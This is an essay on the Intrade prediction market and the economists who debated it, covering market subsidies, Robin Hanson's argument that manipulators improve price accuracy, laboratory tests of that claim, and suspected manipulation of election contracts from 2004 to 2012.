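# Robin Hanson, Justin Wolfers and Other Prediction-Market Advocates on Intrade

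## What Intrade was and what economists wanted from it

Intrade was an online exchange in Dublin where people bet real money on elections, wars, court rulings and other public events. It was a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens. It opened in 1999, lost its American customers late in 2012 and stopped trading in March 2013. While it operated, economists who favoured such markets used its prices, defended them and disagreed about what they were for. Among the most prominent were Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who invented trading rules for prediction markets, and Justin Wolfers, who was at the University of Pennsylvania for much of the period. Wolfers did much of his work on the subject with Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Stanford and later at Dartmouth.

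### Contracts and prices

An Intrade contract paid $10 if its event happened and nothing if it did not. The exchange quoted prices from 0 to 100 points, each point worth ten cents, so a contract at 60 cost $6. Intrade took no side in the bets. Traders posted offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), and a trade went through whenever a bid matched an ask. Someone who thought an event unlikely could sell a contract without owning one, and then owed $10 if the event happened.

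A trader who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance of happening will buy a contract that costs $6, because it is worth $7 to her on average. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent will sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and journalists read the price it settles at as a probability. For example, The Wall Street Journal's *Prediction Traders Put Their Money on Obama* (2008) reported a price of $7.12 for Barack Obama's nomination as a 71 percent chance.

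In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) work out where the price settles, assuming that an extra dollar matters less to traders the richer they are (logarithmic utility). For a contract that pays $1, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is e will buy w(e − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, and will sell if that number is negative. Purchases must equal sales, so the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If one trader has $300 and believes the probability is 70 percent, and another has $100 and believes it is 30 percent, they will trade at 60 cents. Whether the price is also a good estimate depends on who has put up the money. In an earlier survey, *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) noted that a price can differ from a probability when the event would also make traders richer or poorer in other ways, since some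 of them will then pay extra for insurance. They thought the stakes on these exchanges were too small for most people to care about this.

The economists use four terms throughout their writing. An informed trader trades because he knows or has worked out something the price does not yet reflect. A noise trader bets for fun, out of loyalty, or to hedge, so his trades carry no information about the outcome. Hanson also counts would-be manipulators as noise traders. A thin market has so little money on offer that a modest order moves the price. A subsidy is money that a sponsor puts into a market to give informed traders something to win.

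### The company and its users

Ron Bernstein and Sean McNamara founded Intrade. In 2003 it merged into TradeSports, a Dublin betting exchange that did much of its business in sport, and John Delaney ran the combined company. Studies from those years therefore use the name TradeSports, while later ones use Intrade. The two sites became separate companies in 2007, and TradeSports closed the next year. By February 2008 Intrade had 73,000 account holders. Delaney told The Wall Street Journal that the vast majority of them traded in American politics, although the exchange had offered 60,000 markets in 2007.

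Delaney also gave economists his trading records, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz built research on them. The best example is Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, which appeared in the month of the invasion. TradeSports had listed a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date, and the economists took its price as the probability of war. As a check, they compared it with the odds of invasion that the journalist William Saletan published in Slate. The correlation was 0.88, and Saletan told them he had not known the betting existed. They then compared changes in the contract's price with changes in oil and share prices from September 2002 to early February 2003. A ten-point rise in the probability of war went with a rise of about $1 in the price of a barrel of oil and a fall of about 1.5 percent in the S&P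 500. By extrapolation, a move from no chance of war to certainty would add $10 to the price of a barrel and take 15 percent off shares. With the probability at 75 percent and oil at $35, this implied an oil price of $27.50 without a war and $37.50 with one.

This is ingenious, and it is easy to see why the authors were excited. But it draws large conclusions from small price movements in a contract with about $78,000 of total trading (the version dated June 2003), and it assumes that whatever moved both prices was news about the war. They did allow for one other cause, the political crisis in Venezuela's oil industry. Their later work suggests how badly the method can go wrong. In 2004 the contract on George W. Bush's re-election tracked the S&P 500 so closely that a simple regression implied his victory would raise share prices by 20 percent, when in fact bad economic news was hurting both.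 On election night, with little else going on, the contract climbed from 30 to over 90 and shares rose about 1.5 percent, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz scaled to an effect of 2.5 percent. The Iraq estimate has no similar event to check it against. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (2006), which they wrote with Erik Snowberg of Caltech, looked at elections back to 1880 and put the rise in share prices from electing a Republican at 2 to 3 percent.

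Hanson instead wanted people with a question to be able to buy an answer from these markets, above all an answer about what would follow from a decision. The slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* illustrate this with a troop movement. One set of contracts gives the chance of war if the United States moves its troops, another gives the chance if it does not, and the decision-maker compares them. He listed thin markets among the problems, and this is a serious one because few people bet on such things for fun. TradeSports did well with presidents and *American Idol*, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz noticed that volume fell fast as the subject got more wonkish.

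### The argument over who should pay

That difference in aims became public on 18 July 2012, in Casey Mulligan's New York Times column *Can Prediction Markets Show Us the Way?* (Mulligan 2012). Mulligan, a Chicago economist, praised prediction markets' forecasting record but found their existence puzzling. If the only reason to trade is superior knowledge, then anyone who accepts your bet probably knows more than you do, and you should decline. A market therefore cannot survive on insiders alone. It needs a second purpose that brings in other people, and for sport and politics that purpose is entertainment. The entertainment then affects the price, since fans may overpay for the home team.

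A model Wolfers and Zitzewitz published in 2006 shows the mechanism. It assumes an event at even odds and a dealer with no costs who stands ready to buy or sell. Informed traders know the outcome, and noise traders buy or sell at random. If one trader in five is informed, the dealer must ask 60 and bid 40 to break even, because a buy order is evidence that the event will happen. If half are informed, he must ask 75 and bid 25. If all are, he asks 100 and bids 0, and nobody trades.

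In *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, a handbook chapter dated 13 June 2012 and issued that July, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz applied the same reasoning to market design. They wrote that markets fail when they attract too few noise traders. The question has to be interesting, the knowledge has to be spread among many people, and the contract has to be precise. Precision can make a contract dull. In 2003, a contract on a new United Nations resolution about Iraq was better specified than one on Saddam's fall but was traded much less. Markets on Supreme Court nominees had routinely failed, probably because everyone knew that a few insiders had the answer.

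Hanson replied to both on the day of Mulligan's column, in *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a market needs no second purpose if someone who wants the information pays for it. In his view, noise traders subsidise a market for free, and a sponsor can put up the money where they stay away. A market that gets no trade without a sponsor has failed only to get work done for free. He called Intrade a "gamified" market, where hobbyists pay the exchange for the pleasure of answering. His own model was the "information prize", a standing offer that costs the sponsor nothing if nobody supplies the information.

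A subsidized dealer doesn't need to break even. If he is prepared to lose a fixed sum, he can keep his bid and ask close together and let informed traders take his money. He shifts both quotes a step after each trade, so the price gradually comes to reflect what those traders know.

Hanson is right against Mulligan as a point of logic, but it is less clear that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had made a mistake. Their 2004 survey says that trade can be subsidised. Their 2006 paper says the approach can work if the information is worth the cost and there is "a willing financier", but warns that traders might game a badly designed subsidy. The 2012 chapter describes Microsoft's subsidised internal market and allows that the subsidy may be "a small price to pay". The remaining disagreement was about emphasis, and it is clearest in the chapter's closing claim that the real promise of these markets lies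 in testing economic models, more than in predicting particular events. Hanson compared this to saying that the real promise of democracy is that academics get to study votes.

The hard part was finding someone willing to finance a market, and Hanson granted that buyers may offer less for the information than it costs to supply. Scott Sumner, an economist who wanted the Federal Reserve to guide its policy by a futures market in national income, took Hanson's side on 20 July in *Robin Hanson on prediction markets*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion. He suggested that the Fed spend millions, or even tens of millions, of dollars to make such a futures market attractive, whereas Intrade had no sponsor on that scale.

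### The Iraqi weapons contracts

The sharpest exchange was over contracts that TradeSports had listed in 2003 on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Each contract had its own deadline, the earliest in May and the latest in September of that year. Prices implied that a find was very likely, but no weapons were found. Snowberg and colleagues cited this as an extreme case in which there was "no information at all to aggregate", since people in Iraq who might have known something were unlikely to be trading. Hanson called that an error. He argued that direct knowledge existed but cost far more than the market offered for it, while easily obtained clues were plentiful, and he was fairly sure that traders had used them.

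Hanson is right about the wording, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz had put it better themselves eight years earlier, when they wrote that the public information was "of dubious quality" and misled traders along with everyone else. But the chapter's practical warning stands. A price based on poor information looks the same as one based on good information, and someone reading a 2003 quote could not tell which it was. More money would have helped only if it reached someone inside the Iraqi programme who had an account and was willing to risk trading. A commenter on Hanson's post concluded that the answer may depend on the size of the subsidy, and that a sponsor may have no way of knowing how much is enough. That makes Hanson's position hard to test, because he can blame any bad price on too small a subsidy.

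### A subsidised market on Intrade

Peter McCluskey, an investor who contributed to Overcoming Bias, had already tried the experiment. On 4 January 2008 he announced six subsidised Intrade contracts in *Subsidized Intrade Contracts Conditional on Presidential Election*, on his blog Bayesian Investor. Four were conditional contracts, which are used to estimate what to expect of one event given another. They covered the growth of federal debt and the number of American troops in Iraq, each under a Democratic and a non-Democratic president. The other two were bets on whether oil or Treasury bond futures would move in the same direction as the Democrats' chances on election day.

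A conditional price is calculated by dividing one price by another. On 12 February 2008 Obama's contract for the nomination stood at 71.2 and his contract for the presidency at 48.9. He could hardly become president without being nominated, so the prices implied a 48.9/71.2, or 69 percent, chance of the presidency if nominated. McCluskey's debt contracts worked the same way, except that the result was an expected amount. The Democratic contract paid only if a Democrat won, from 0 points for no new debt up to 100 for $1 trillion or more. Dividing its price by the chance of a Democratic win should therefore give the expected payoff if a Democrat won.

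McCluskey's subsidy was a computer program that followed a rule of Hanson's. It began by offering to buy 115 of each of the four conditional contracts at 48.80 and to sell 115 at 51.20, according to his *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* (2008). It raised both prices a step when traders bought all 115, and lowered both a step when traders sold it all 115. It could lose at most about $42,000 over all six contracts.

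In *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008), another Overcoming Bias contributor checked the results using prices from 28 July. The Democratic debt contract had a bid of 51.2 and an ask of 53.7, while the contract on a Democratic victory had a bid of 66.7 and an ask of 67.4. Dividing the debt bid by the victory ask, and the debt ask by the victory bid, gives a range of 76.0 to 80.5, or new debt of roughly $760 to $805 billion if a Democrat won. Intrade also had unsubsidised contracts on growth, unemployment and crime under Obama or John McCain. Their spreads ranged from large to enormous, some had no offers at all, and the contributor reported that none had ever traded. He called the subsidised contracts "a rather spectacular success".

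McCluskey disagreed in the comments on Overcoming Bias, pointing out that a few of the unsubsidised contracts had traded, since he had bought and sold two of them in June. One of his own prices also made no sense, because the same division puts the non-Democratic debt contract at 103 to 112, when it could never pay more than 100. A trader could sell it at 34.4, buy a non-Democratic victory at 33.3, and keep the difference whatever happened. It is not surprising that people left this trade alone, since it earned only eleven cents and, if the exchange wanted full cover for both bets, tied up about ten dollars until November or longer.

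After the election, McCluskey reviewed the whole record in a blog post, *How well did the subsidies that I provided for some Intrade contracts…*. The impossible debt price had persisted about 48 percent of the time. The autumn's financial crisis should have raised expected debt under either party, but he could see no such effect. He concluded that the four conditional contracts had provided no valuable information about what the election would change. The oil contract did a little better. In September it indicated lower oil prices if Obama won, and oil did dip in the hours when the result became certain, though McCluskey wanted several repetitions before he trusted it.

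The subsidy narrowed spreads and brought some trading, but it produced very little information. It may have been too small, or too few people may have known about it; the contracts' pages didn't mention it. One trader, who estimated that he accounted for about a third of the volume, wrote to McCluskey that he had seen little reason to work out what the debt or troop figures should be. Traders could consistently sell the non-Democratic contracts for at least the price of a McCain victory without having an opinion about debt or Iraq.

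## Hanson's argument that manipulators make prices more accurate

Intrade had few sponsors, but Hanson thought that people who tried to distort a price would unintentionally reward informed traders much as a sponsor does. Price manipulation means trading at an expected loss to change what observers of the price believe. Suppose a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the campaign buys the candidate's contract at 60 so that newspapers will report a lead. On average, the campaign loses ten points, or a dollar, on each contract, and the seller gains that dollar.

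Hanson had a particular reason to care about manipulation, because he had helped design the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for bets on events in the Middle East that the Pentagon cancelled in July 2003. Some critics feared that terrorists would trade in it to draw attention away from their real targets, although it would not have offered bets on the place or time of attacks. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that a market with few participants might give a false sense of security or alarm.

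### The model and the blog post

Hanson answered eight months later in a working paper with the economist Ryan Oprea. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea 2004) starts from a standard model of trading in which a dealer sees the total of all orders but not who placed them. Some orders come from informed traders and the rest are noise, so the dealer sets the price at his best estimate of the asset's value given the total. The paper adds a manipulator who cares about his trading profit but also wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. His loss from missing the target grows with the square of the distance between the target and the price.

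They found that the average target, meaning the one other traders expect, does not affect prices. Greater uncertainty about the target makes prices more accurate because it raises the returns to informed trading. In the published version, *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Oprea are more cautious, saying only that more uncertainty "can increase average price accuracy", and the title changed to match.

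Hanson made this argument in *Rah Price Manipulators*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that cites the 2009 article. Matt Yglesias, a political blogger, had objected to a proposal for futures markets in climate change. He wrote that coal and oil companies already pay people to mislead the public, so they would happily lose money in a prediction market if that weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson replied that such manipulators "would be good for climate change futures markets", provided almost anyone could trade. He acknowledged that this was not guaranteed, because the theory rests on assumptions and the evidence did not cover every case, but he thought the theory and evidence were enough to presume that rich manipulators would not be a disaster.

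In Hanson's argument, a manipulator is a kind of noise trader. Other people expect to win money from him, so more of them trade, and they spend more effort finding out what the contract is worth. The price then reflects more information than it would without him. Giberson quotes Tim Harford, an economics columnist, who wrote that manipulators are "effectively subsidising the market and paying other traders to pay attention".

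Hanson granted that a manipulator's trades move the price. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, the price rises as the manipulator buys more. Hanson called this the ex post effect. The ex ante effect is an average over everything the manipulator might have wanted and everything anyone might have known. Other traders know in advance that a manipulator may turn up, so they prepare for him, and Hanson claimed that on average this preparation makes the price more accurate by a larger amount than the manipulation makes it less accurate. A day when somebody pushed a price to a silly level therefore doesn't refute his argument.

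### A worked example

Albert Kyle introduced the dealer model in 1985, and Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, treats it as the seminal account of strategic trading. A one-period version with a single informed trader is enough to show the mechanism. This version is much simpler than Hanson and Oprea's model because its manipulator adds random orders instead of choosing them to hit a target.

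Suppose everyone's first estimate of a contract's value is 50 points, with a standard deviation of S = 20. The noise traders' net order averages zero, with a standard deviation of N = 100 contracts. One trader can pay to learn the true value, and the dealer knows whether he has paid. If he has, his best strategy is to buy N/S = 5 contracts for every point the value is above 50, or sell 5 for every point it is below. The dealer moves the price by S/2N = 0.1 points for each contract in the total order. So if the value is 70, the informed trader buys 100 contracts, the price rises to 60 on average, and he makes an average of 10 points per contract. Averaged over all possible values, his profit is SN/2 = 1,000 points, or $100.

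If the research costs $150, he won't do it. The dealer then knows that every order is noise and leaves the price at 50, so the variance of the price's error is S² = 400.

A manipulator whose orders nobody can predict adds to this noise. If his orders have a standard deviation of about 173 contracts, the total noise has a standard deviation of √(100² + 173²), or about 200, because the variances of independent orders add. This doubles the informed trader's expected profit to $200, which is more than the research costs. Trading on that research halves the variance of the price's error to 200, so the typical error falls from 20 points to about 14.

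The ex post effect remains. Each contract now moves the price by 0.05 points, so a manipulator who buys 200 contracts raises it by ten points and misleads anyone who looks at it that day. But on average the price is closer to the truth than it was when nobody had gathered any information.

The example also shows why a manipulator's target doesn't affect the price when it is expected. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 100 contracts, the dealer subtracts 100 from the total before he sets the price. If the manipulator then buys nothing, the price drops by five points, so he has to spend money just to keep it from falling.

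One commenter on *Rah Price Manipulators* asked why a market that can neutralise a manipulator doesn't also neutralise an insider, since both just look like someone betting against the consensus. The reply was a curt instruction to read the post again. The example provides a better answer. The dealer can't tell the two apart and partly discounts both, so the informed trader, who knows the value is 70, moves the price only to 60.

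All of the improvement comes from the research. If the informed trader already knows the value and doesn't have to pay for research, he doubles his orders to ten contracts a point when the noise doubles. The dealer halves his response to each order, and the variance of the error stays at 200. The manipulator has made the informed trader richer without making the price more accurate. If the trader can't afford to double his orders and stays at five contracts a point, the variance rises from 200 to 320, so the manipulator has made the price less accurate. Whether manipulators help depends on how much research responds to profit and how much money informed traders can bring to the market.

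### The assumptions and the objections to them

Hanson and Oprea assume that traders are indifferent to risk, that trading costs nothing and that nobody has a limited budget. They also assume that there is one manipulator, that he is rational, and that everyone knows how strongly he wants to move the price but not in which direction. They grant that a reader can "reasonably question the empirical relevance" of models built on such assumptions.

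A software engineer commenting on Hanson's post objected that an unlimited budget was a best case, and that a design should also be checked against the average and worst cases. He saw no reason to think that traders would know how badly an oil company wanted to move a price. He also asked how a climate market would define its question and measure the outcome, because a noisy measurement would give manipulators more room. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that economists do not expect models to be exactly realistic and that one post can't deal with every issue. That is fair about modelling in general, but it doesn't answer the objection about budgets, and the budget assumption is the one that matters most when the worry is about rich manipulators. Another commenter did answer it, arguing that outsiders who believe a large player is distorting the price think they can sell a dollar for more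 than a dollar, and that with no barriers to entry the money available to do so is huge.

Intrade had barriers, however. Traders had to deposit cash in an Irish account and leave it there until the contract settled. McCluskey's impossible debt price had shown that people will ignore a certain profit if it is small and ties up their money for months. A climate contract might tie it up for decades, and a manipulator could hold the price where he wanted it and sell out shortly before settlement. Hanson's defence is therefore much stronger for short contracts than for long ones.

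Michael Giberson, an economist who blogged at Knowledge Problem, applied the argument to Intrade in *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*. He thought a trader could easily move an Intrade price for a short time by buying up the standing offers, but would need enough money to satisfy everyone who wanted to bet against him to keep it there. Giberson records in *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* that Wolfers's collaborator Zitzewitz answered with a post subtitled "Accuracy Isn't Everything", so the advocates did not all welcome manipulators. Even if Hanson is right that manipulators make prices more accurate on average, someone who makes a decision while a price is wrong does not benefit from its being more accurate on other days.

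Other theorists have reached less optimistic results using different models. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a market scoring rule, a kind of automated market maker that Hanson invented. Their manipulator wants the highest possible price, whatever it costs him, and his best strategy is to randomly imitate traders who have received very good news. If the other traders don't know that he exists, the final price can be less accurate than an earlier one. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far any one trade can move the price. A model of online ratings, *reputation markets*, reaches an intermediate result. Once users can pay for information, their uncertainty about the manipulator's intentions neither increases nor reduces the errors.

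### Laboratory tests

Hanson wrote that two laboratory papers had confirmed the theory's predictions. The theory predicts that manipulators do no harm and that they make prices more accurate by paying for research. The experiments bear almost entirely on the first prediction, because the experimenters gave traders their information free, and no trader could respond to a manipulator by learning more.

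Hanson, Oprea and the experimental economist David Porter published the earliest of these tests in 2006. Their asset paid one of three amounts. They told half the traders one amount it would not pay and told the other half the other wrong amount, so the traders had enough information between them to work out the payout. In some sessions they also gave half the traders a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, the other traders allowed for the upward pressure and the manipulation had no effect. Everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go, so this is good evidence for the claim about expected targets but little evidence about unpredictable ones. The manipulators were also weak. They had no more money than anyone else and could not coordinate, and each would have preferred to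 let the others bear the losses.

*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, again including Hanson, tested how manipulation affects people who read the price. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader got a private clue that was right two times in three. Observers who had no clues and could not trade watched the market and guessed the value, earning a fixed sum if they were right. The experimenters then gave some traders a target value and a bonus for each observer who guessed it. Without manipulators, prices captured only part of the traders' information but still helped observers do better than chance. The manipulators tried to move prices but did not make the observers' guesses less accurate. This supports the claim that manipulators do no harm, in the form that matters most for policy, though the manipulators still had to bear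 their own trading losses.

Porter then helped design a much harder test. Deck and colleagues kept the two-in-three clues. If five of the eight clues pointed to the asset being worth 100, for example, a price reflecting all of them would be 80. Eight traders each started a round with 300 units of laboratory money, and the manipulator got 1,200, a third of all the money in the market. He knew the true value, and the experimenters ignored his trading results and paid him only for the money that outside forecasters put on the wrong outcome. If they put all of it there, he earned $12.50 for a three-minute round. The other traders knew that a manipulator might be present but not when.

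Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price that would have reflected all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 in a version with extra cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. The forecasters' bets became useless, and those of people new to the experiment tended to be wrong, with a correlation of −0.51 with the truth. The manipulators also made money in almost 70 percent of the rounds in which they traded, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average. This is awkward for Hanson, whose mechanism depends on other traders expecting to profit from the manipulator. A 2010 blog post, *prediction market manipulation*, had cited the earlier experiments as evidence that informed traders gain in this way.

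Some limits of the experiment work in Hanson's favour. Deck and colleagues deliberately designed it to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each version. A manipulator who knows the answer is not a noise trader in Hanson's sense, and his knowledge may explain why he made money. Most importantly, nobody could enter the market from outside to bet against him. But Hanson's theory depends on that outside money, and an exchange has to be able to attract it. A thinly traded contract on Intrade might resemble this laboratory market more than the open market in Hanson's post.

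The manipulators had left some information intact. They took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the bids and asks. The balance between waiting buyers and waiting sellers therefore still pointed towards the truth, and the most successful forecasters used it. Trading volume also rose by more than half in manipulated rounds, which might warn observers of manipulation. A manipulator who knew that observers were watching the waiting orders could place false ones too.

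A robot did a milder version of the same thing in an experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010), which Deck and colleagues also describe. It bought early and sold late regardless of the price. This raised average prices when the asset was worth little and some traders knew its exact value, but made little difference in other cases. It had no significant effect on the last price. Here too, the manipulator made a profit and the humans lost money.

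Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked whether decision-makers would trust a price that someone might have manipulated. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter in 2018 and 2019, each with eight traders and four "managers". The traders bought and sold contracts on three possible states of the world, and their clues together revealed the true one. The managers saw the trading prices, then voted for a policy. Each manager earned 400 units from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one, and earned a guaranteed 100 from the status quo. In some rounds, two traders stood to gain 1,000 if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

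The true state had the highest price in over 90 percent of markets without manipulators. In markets with manipulators, it had the highest price 75 percent of the time if everyone knew they were there, and 68 percent of the time if people knew only that there was an even chance of it. For Hanson's ex ante comparison, the true state had the highest price in about 80 percent of all markets where people thought manipulators were possible, against 93 percent of those where everyone knew there were none. The possibility of manipulation made prices less accurate on average, although the traders again had no way to buy more information.

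In rounds where managers feared manipulators but none were present, prices were as reliable as ever, yet the managers gave up 37 percent of what they could have earned by choosing the right policy. When manipulators were active, managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and taken the safe 100. If they had followed the highest price, they would still have earned an average of 200 in the 75 percent case and about 144 in the other. Hanson and Oprea's model concerns the accuracy of the price, so it can't capture what managers lose by distrusting it.

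The manipulators in Exeter mostly failed to push the price of their favoured state above that of the true one, but they did blur the difference between the two. This fits Hanson's view that an interested party can't reliably steer a price, but it offers little reassurance in the case he was arguing about. Yglesias's polluters wanted to stop a law, and a price that nobody trusts might help them nearly as much as a false one.

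Hanson could reply that other sources of advice are worse, and some evidence supports this. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu (2020), whose work Choo and colleagues summarise, compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets did better, but participants and outside observers said they trusted the groups more.

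## How advocates explained Intrade prices that looked wrong, 2004 to 2012

People watching TradeSports and Intrade saw only prices and orders, so they had to guess at traders' motives, whereas laboratory experimenters know who the manipulators are because they pay them. Between 2004 and 2012, advocates themselves raised some of the suspicions of manipulation, and they also had to defend two prominent forecasts that turned out wrong.

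### The Bush contract in 2004

In the minutes after 2:30 p.m. on 15 October 2004, TradeSports' contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 points to 10. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor had done the selling. The financier George Soros was rumoured to be the seller, but he denied it. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied the exchange's records of every trade in those weeks. They also looked at 13 September, when heavy selling lowered the price by 13 points in fourteen minutes.

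The price returned to its normal range about 45 minutes after the September selling stopped and about three minutes after the October selling stopped. The October seller would have lost more than ten percent if he had bought his contracts back immediately. But Rhode and Strumpf would not call the attack a failure. It took about $20,000 and earned coverage in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

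McCluskey, who later subsidised contracts on Intrade, warned on Bayesian Investor against treating the recovery as strong evidence that manipulation doesn't matter. He argued that an experienced trader would be far more patient than someone who drove a price from 55 to 10 in one go. He also found Hanson's theory unconvincing because it assumed that traders don't mind risk. A commenter, evidently Hanson or Oprea since he mentioned "our lab experiments", replied that the stakes in thin markets are tiny compared with traders' wealth.

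McCluskey also complained that TradeSports required cash on deposit for every order, including orders that would probably never trade. This discouraged people from leaving bids far below the current price, and without such bids one seller can push a price a long way down.

### Clinton in 2007 and McCain in 2008

Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves pointed out the next prices that looked wrong. In May 2007, over two weeks with almost no news, the contract on Hillary Clinton becoming president rose from about 25 to 40, while the contract on her winning the Democratic nomination stayed at about 50. These prices implied that her chance of winning the election if nominated had risen from 50 percent (25/50) to 80 percent (40/50). Either traders had learned that she was close to unbeatable in the general election, and thought Democratic voters wouldn't care, or one of the prices was wrong.

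Zitzewitz had already described the anomaly at a conference, and the buyer had held firm against the selling that followed. Wolfers then asked the economics blog Marginal Revolution to publicise it, to test whether more attention would correct the price. The blog did so in *Justin Wolfers wants to know*, but added that Koleman Strumpf saw no manipulation. Tim Harford, whom Giberson quotes, thought manipulation was almost impossible to prove and suggested that a rival might have bought the contract to make Clinton look like a manipulator.

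The price could stay wrong because traders had little incentive to correct it. A trader could sell the presidency contract at 40 and buy the nomination contract at 50, for a net cost of ten points. The pair would pay 100 points if Clinton won the nomination and lost the election. If she had an even chance in each contest, the bet was worth 25 points, for an expected profit of 15 points, or $1.50. But the trader would most likely lose a dollar, and if the exchange required full cover for both trades, would have to leave $11 in Dublin for about eighteen months.

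In autumn 2008 somebody repeatedly bought John McCain's contract when few people were trading. Wolfers and David Rothschild, then a doctoral student at Wolfers's university, listed the purchases in The Wall Street Journal (*Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, 2008). One burst of buying at about 8 a.m. on a Tuesday raised the price from 47 to 51, and another at 11 p.m. that Thursday raised it from 42 to 47. Two more came during the first presidential debate, while instant polls showed Barack Obama winning it.

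Rothschild and Wolfers suspected manipulation because of how the buyer traded. A buyer seeking a profit tries not to push up the price, because he would have to pay more, but this buyer seemed to want to move it as much as possible. Intrade's swing-state contracts hardly reacted, and neither did prices on Betfair, a larger British exchange. Rothschild and Wolfers granted that they could not prove manipulation.

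Wei (2012) reports in *Trying to game Intrade* that Alex Tabarrok, an economist at Marginal Revolution, took the episode as support for Hanson and Oprea. Tabarrok argued that the manipulator was offering informed investors "a free lunch". That may be true, but it doesn't establish that the price became more accurate. Rothschild and Wolfers thought some of the effect might have lingered. When they wrote, Obama was at 64 on Intrade and 74 on Betfair, although his chance of winning Colorado, the state most likely to decide the election, was 68 percent on both exchanges.

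### The Romney trader of 2012

On the morning of 23 October 2012, Mitt Romney's contract jumped from 41 to over 49 in seconds and took six minutes to fall back. Wolfers estimated that somebody had spent $17,800 and lost $1,250 of it, according to *Massive Position On Intrade Presidential Betting Markets Causes Wild Swing* in International Business Times. He said it might have been a typing error. He concluded that manipulating a price briefly is easy, but that having a lasting effect is "hard, and expensive".

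Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, thought naive traders had overreacted to rumours of an announcement by Donald Trump. He reasoned that a competent manipulator would leave large standing orders in both candidates' contracts to hold the prices in place. At about 3:30 p.m. on election day he found such orders, with blocks of bids for Romney at 28 to 30 and offers of Obama at 70 to 72, backed by roughly $240,000. They stood for hours as news came in, and anyone with better information could have traded against them.

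By then Intrade's prices had differed from those on other exchanges for weeks. In *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robert Wiblin put the gap at 5 to 10 points for about three weeks and 8 to 15 points in the last 48 hours. He and some colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had bet on Obama at Intrade and on Romney elsewhere, and each made about $500 whoever won. Wiblin thought one person might have caused the gap. About 600,000 Obama contracts had changed hands in a day, and losing ten points, or a dollar, on each would cost $600,000. Including the earlier weeks, he estimated a total cost of about $1 million.

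Intrade's co-founder Ron Bernstein later gave Rothschild and Sethi the anonymized trading records. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2015), they followed 6,300 accounts through about 287,000 transactions over two years. One account, which they call Trader B, bet almost only on Romney or against Obama. It supplied about a quarter of all the money on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks. It lost $6.9 million, by far the largest loss in the data.

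Wiblin's estimate is still plausible. Trader B traded about 2.06 million contracts, and overpaying by 5 to 10 points on each comes to about $1 million to $2 million. Trader B would have lost the rest even at fair prices, because the bet was on the losing candidate.

The records also confirmed that Trader B had placed the election-day orders. He spent more than $375,000 holding prices steady for ninety minutes from 7:30 p.m. When he withdrew at about 9 p.m., as voting ended in Colorado, Obama's price jumped to the Betfair level. The gap reopened when he returned an hour later with lower bids for Romney. One of Sethi's readers had suggested that the 9 p.m. jump came from television networks calling Pennsylvania for Obama. Sethi answered that the floor under Romney's price gave way a few minutes before that call.

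Rothschild and Sethi could not determine the trader's motive. Someone who believed Romney would win should have bought his contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper, but Betfair was hard for an American to use. Hedging looked unlikely. If share prices rose with Romney's chances, as they had with Bush's in 2004, a bet on him might have protected someone who stood to lose from a rising market. But during the first debate of 2012, Obama's price fell from 71 to about 65 and S&P futures also slipped a little. That also counts against the idea that the trader was trying to lift the stock market through Intrade. Rothschild and Sethi thought it more plausible that he wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout. If so, he probably failed, because Obama remained the favourite on Intrade throughout, as Sethi pointed out in HuffPost's *One Trader Apparently Lost Millions Boosting Romney On Intrade*.

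The case is awkward for Hanson's argument. Trader B's losses went to other traders, and the biggest winner made $867,059 betting mostly on Obama. If Trader B was a manipulator, he therefore paid the subsidy that Hanson's theory calls for. The price still stayed several points away from Betfair's for weeks. Hanson could answer that his claim concerns the average over many markets, which one election can't refute. But the mechanism should have worked best in this kind of market, because it was Intrade's busiest.

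### Whether opposing money could get in

Hanson's defence works only if almost anyone can bet against a manipulator, which was only partly true on Intrade. Wiblin explained that Americans could not fund an account by card and had to use a bank transfer, which took at least two days and cost over $20. Other customers could use cards, but only up to $2,000 in the first month and $5,000 after that. Opening an account took another day or two. Someone who started manipulating prices on the last weekend of a campaign could therefore expect few new customers to bet against him before the vote.

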